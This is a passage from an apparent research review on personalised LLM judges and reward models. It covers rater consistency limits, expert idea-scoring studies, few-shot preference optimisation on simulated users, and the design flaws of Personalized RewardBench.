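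The highest accuracy a personalised judge can reach depends on how often raters would repeat their own votes. If they would repeat 60% of them, a perfect personalised judge choosing among three labels could match between 60% and 75%, and 58.1% would be a good result. If they would repeat 90%, the limit would be between 90% and 95%, and a judge at 58.1% would be missing most of what there is to learn.

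The same gap makes votes against the majority hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many reflect a lasting taste. He and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind is unlikely to help much with raters who often disagree with others. But if those raters are merely inconsistent, better data wouldn't help either.

### Experts scoring business ideas

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) used the same control, examples from other raters, but studied scores instead of votes. Its data are 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts scored up to six qualities, such as technical validity and market size, and they often agreed no more than they would by chance. The four Qwen3 judges saw up to nine earlier scores from either the target expert or other experts, always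 for ideas from different patents.

For most qualities and models, the judge agreed more with an expert when it was given that expert's past scores. Some of this advantage could come from learning how strict the expert is, for example that they rarely give more than 2 out of 4. That wouldn't help the judge predict a vote, because a strict expert still has to pick one of two responses.

Hirota and colleagues also checked whether the judge and the expert put the same ideas in the top half of their rankings, which largely removes the effect of strictness. Giving the judge the expert's own examples raised the overlap from 49% to 67% for market size and from 46% to 62% for technical validity, but lowered it from 68% to 56% for innovativeness and from 66% to 64% for competitive advantage. Experts seem to have lasting standards that a judge can learn for some qualities, but personalising a judge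 can also make it worse.

### Training on simulated raters

Few people have cast hundreds of votes, so Singh and colleagues trained a model on artificial ones. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation, shows a language model several of one user's votes and trains it to predict another vote by the same user. After practising on many users, the model should be able to adapt to a new one from a few votes. The researchers generated more than a million votes from simulated users with written personalities. The model's score for a response is

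score = β × log(probability after training, given the user's votes / probability before training)

where β is a constant. The model predicts a vote for the response with the higher score.

In one test, 50 real people each voted on a set of comparisons, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way then answered new questions for them. They preferred its answers to the original model's 68% of the time. This is evidence that patterns learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones, but the test measured how well the model wrote responses, not how well it predicted votes.

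Singh and colleagues tested prediction on PRISM, where their method reached 82.8% and training on pooled votes reached 61.7%. That 21-point gain is far larger than others reported on PRISM. P-GenRM gained two to three points over a pooled model, while *PRISM-X* and Chen and colleagues found that adapting to individuals added little.

The paper doesn't report error margins or how it split the votes between examples and predictions, and the split could matter a great deal. PRISM participants often rated several responses to the same prompt, so one prompt can produce several comparisons. If the examples show that a participant preferred X to Y and Y to Z, the model can infer that they prefer X to Z without learning anything about their tastes. Until someone repeats the test with separate prompts for the examples and the predictions, the 82.8% result is weak evidence of how well a judge can predict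 preferences from past votes.

### A personal benchmark that holds no votes

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise the response that suits a particular user, but its labels aren't that user's choices. Each of the 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that the person who asked it cared about. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers those points and another that avoids them, and the benchmark counts the first as preferred.

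Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest accuracy on any of the three topics, 75.9%, with no information about the user. A judge can reach this score without personalising, because many of the listed points are ones most people would want covered. The preferred responses were also better in general. Human checkers rated them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others.

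Reward models built for personalisation did worse than the best general ones. A reward model with SynthesizeMe scored between 58% and 62%, and PAL scored close to chance. But these scores are weak evidence of how well the methods would predict a real rater's votes, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the methods had no earlier votes to learn from.
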